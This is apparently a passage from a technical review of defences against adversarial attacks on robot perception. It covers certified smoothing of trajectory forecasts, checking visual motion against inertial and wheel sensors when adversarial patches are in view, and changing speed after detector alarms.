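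Here $\tilde f$ is the smoothed forecast, $q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy outputs falls, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.2$ m and $R=0.1$ m, the median under attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy outputs for the clean input. The program estimates these percentiles from a finite sample, so they have some sampling error.

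The radius covers the whole history. With nine past positions, an $R$ of 0.1 m allows one position to move by 10 cm or all nine by 3.3 cm each. More noise tightens the bounds but tends to make the forecast less accurate, so Bahari and colleagues also filter the noisy histories before forecasting.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a different property, that the forecast's average error stays below a safety threshold $s$. If at least a share $\underline p$ of the noisy runs meets the threshold, with a margin for sampling error, the certified radius is

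$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

With 10,000 samples, even a perfect score gives a radius of only about $3.2\,\sigma$. Covering shifts of up to 1 m in each of eight past positions requires a radius of √8 ≈ 2.8 m, so $\sigma$ must be about 0.9 m.

Without an attack, the effect of that much noise on accuracy depends on the model. On two standard pedestrian datasets, ETH and UCY, smoothing with $\sigma = 1$ m lowered the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.29 to 0.26 m but raised that of MemoNet from 0.21 to 0.59 m. These errors count only the best of 20 forecasts.

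The main tests used a safety threshold of 2 m, at least seven times the models' ordinary error. A forecast that is 2 m off can put a pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road, so a certificate at this threshold doesn't ensure a safe plan. A stricter version of the certificate requires all the likely forecasts to meet the threshold, not just the best one. On one pedestrian's path, smoothed AgentFormer got no certificate at a threshold of 2 m, but it got a certified radius of 0.25 m when the threshold was 3 m.

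The procedure also needs the pedestrian's true future path to check the threshold, so it can certify a model on recorded data, but a robot can't use it to decide whether to trust a live forecast. The median bound of Bahari and colleagues doesn't need the true path when the forecaster has a single output. For models with several outputs, they too certify the one closest to the true path, which requires knowing that path.

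Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing on vehicle forecasts by averaging 20 noisy runs, without certifying the results. They added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produced them. The table compares the undefended model with one of the better-performing smoothed versions in each setting. L-GAP contains simulated left turns, and rounD contains traffic at real roundabouts.

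| Model and data | Clean: undefended → smoothed | Attack up to 1 m: undefended → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 → 1.164 m | 2.952 → 1.428 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 → 0.494 m | 0.747 → 0.569 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 → 0.471 m | 2.057 → 2.020 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 → 0.376 m | 6.335 → 1.104 m |

Smoothing more than doubled the clean error of Trajectron++ on rounD, to at least 0.300 m in every smoothed version, although the abstract says that it didn't compromise clean accuracy. On L-GAP, smoothing had negligible benefit for the same model under attack. The paper doesn't say whether the attacker's gradients were computed through the smoothing, so these figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

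The $\ell_2$ certificate isn't practical for a large image patch. The patch compared earlier with other perturbations had an $\ell_2$ norm of 131. Even if the certified radius were $3.2\,\sigma$, covering that patch would take noise with a standard deviation of about 41 on pixel values from 0 to 1, which would destroy the image. Certificates designed for patches exist for image classifiers, but they guarantee only the predicted label and don't cover estimates of camera motion.

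### Checking visual motion against other sensors

A patch doesn't alter the readings of an inertial measurement unit, whose gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure changes in velocity. The robot can predict its motion from these readings and compare the prediction with the visual estimate.

Some false motions should be easy to expose this way. The hypothetical false turn of 2.4 degrees per step calculated earlier for the fitted patches amounts to roughly 70 degrees per second, which a working gyroscope would immediately contradict. But a constant error in the direction of travel involves no false rotation, and comparison with an accelerometer can't reveal a constant false velocity, only the change when it begins. If the patch is already in view when the system starts, there is no such change to detect.

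Inertial predictions also drift. In drone flights with interrupted vision, *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) reports drift of about 0.08 m after 4 seconds and 0.25–0.30 m after 7. A constant acceleration error of about 0.01 m/s² would produce drift of this size. False visual motion that grew at the same rate would be hard to distinguish from this drift, and would reach 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. A system combining the two sensors may even attribute the disagreement to accelerometer bias and correct the wrong sensor.

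The rendered patches acted much faster. On held-out flights, they added about 3.5 m of error in two seconds, whereas inertial drift at the same rate would be about 2 cm. An inertial check with a correct initial velocity should detect that error. However, TartanVO's 2.6 m error without a patch would also trigger the check, so the check needs more accurate visual odometry.

Comparing the visual and inertial estimates over **longer windows** exposes smaller errors, until inertial drift becomes too large. Suppose the two estimates normally differ by random errors of 1 cm per frame, and a patch adds a steady 0.5 cm per frame. A test that flags single-frame differences above 3 cm would almost never detect the patch. Over 36 frames, the steady part adds up to 18 cm, while the random part typically grows only to 6 cm, so the false motion reaches three standard deviations. An attacker who knows the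 window and threshold can try to keep the false motion below the threshold, but this also limits the damage.

Wheel sensors measure distance, and a difference between the left and right wheels reveals a turn. For a vehicle that can't move sideways, they can also help expose a false sideways motion. But wheels slip, and a small error in wheel diameter produces a steady error in distance. Checking distance alone isn't enough, because the patches caused errors in TartanVO's estimates even when it was given the true step lengths.

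Similar checks within a visual system have the same weakness. ORB-SLAM3 discards inconsistent matches and gives less weight to remaining matches with large discrepancies. *Edge-Enabled VIO with Long-Tracked Features for High-Accuracy Low-Altitude IoT Navigation* (2025) explains that points whose tracking drifts can still mislead the estimate. That drift comes from ordinary matching errors, but a patch could mislead the estimate in the same way.

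*Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Saha, Absur and Debroy, 2025) addresses attacks that make the estimated position drift slowly in systems that combine a camera with inertial sensors and send the computation to another machine. The threat is broader than a patch, because an attacker might also falsify the data or the estimated position as it travels between machines.

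Slow drift is easier to detect when a robot can check its position against a fixed place. *FoundLoc* (2023), a localisation system for drones, matches camera views to a map to correct the drift that builds up in its visual-inertial odometry. This correction could expose a slow false motion that inertial sensors miss, but it relies on place recognition, which attackers can also target.

### Changing speed or route after an alarm

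*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that changes its behaviour when a detector flags attacks. The robot can travel fast or slowly through several zones. In each zone, one speed carries a 10% chance of attack per image and the other 70%, but the robot isn't told which is which. It ignores position estimates from flagged images. After ten alarms, it tries each speed for ten images and continues at the one with fewer alarms.

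The detector is also simulated, and raises alarms at random with one fixed probability for attacked images and another for clean ones. If those probabilities are 75% and 25% respectively, it flags about 30% of images at the safer speed and 60% at the other, a large enough difference to pick the right speed about nine times in ten. If both are 50%, it flags half the images at either speed and gives no useful guidance.

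The table shows the position error along the route for three place-recognition models, averaged over 100 random arrangements of the zones.

| Model | Office: no detector → 75% detector | Campus: no detector → 75% detector |
|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 0.83 → 0.42 m | 1.03 → 0.49 m |
| NetVLAD | 1.35 → 0.69 m | 1.44 → 0.57 m |
| SALAD | 0.60 → 0.25 m | 0.65 → 0.38 m |

The mean error roughly halved, but the largest errors, about 35 m in the office and 81 m on the campus, did not change. One such error could send a robot to the wrong place. Even without an attack, the defence makes the robot discard a quarter of its good position estimates and may make it change speed for no reason.

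These results show how accurate a detector would need to be, but they don't show that such a detector exists. Malone and colleagues altered the models' internal image descriptions instead of the images, and their attacker didn't try to evade the detector. Changing speed also doesn't remove a patch from a wall. The researchers intend speed to stand for any choice the robot can make, such as its route or sensors, and turning away from the wall would be more relevant against a patch.

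A robot could also ignore its camera for a few seconds and rely on inertial sensors. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, a drone that held its position or backed up until it again saw surfaces it had already tracked retained only 2–8% of the error from the outage. The same manoeuvre might help after a patch alarm, but only if the alarm comes before the false motion has corrupted the position estimate and the patch is out of view when the robot starts using its camera again.
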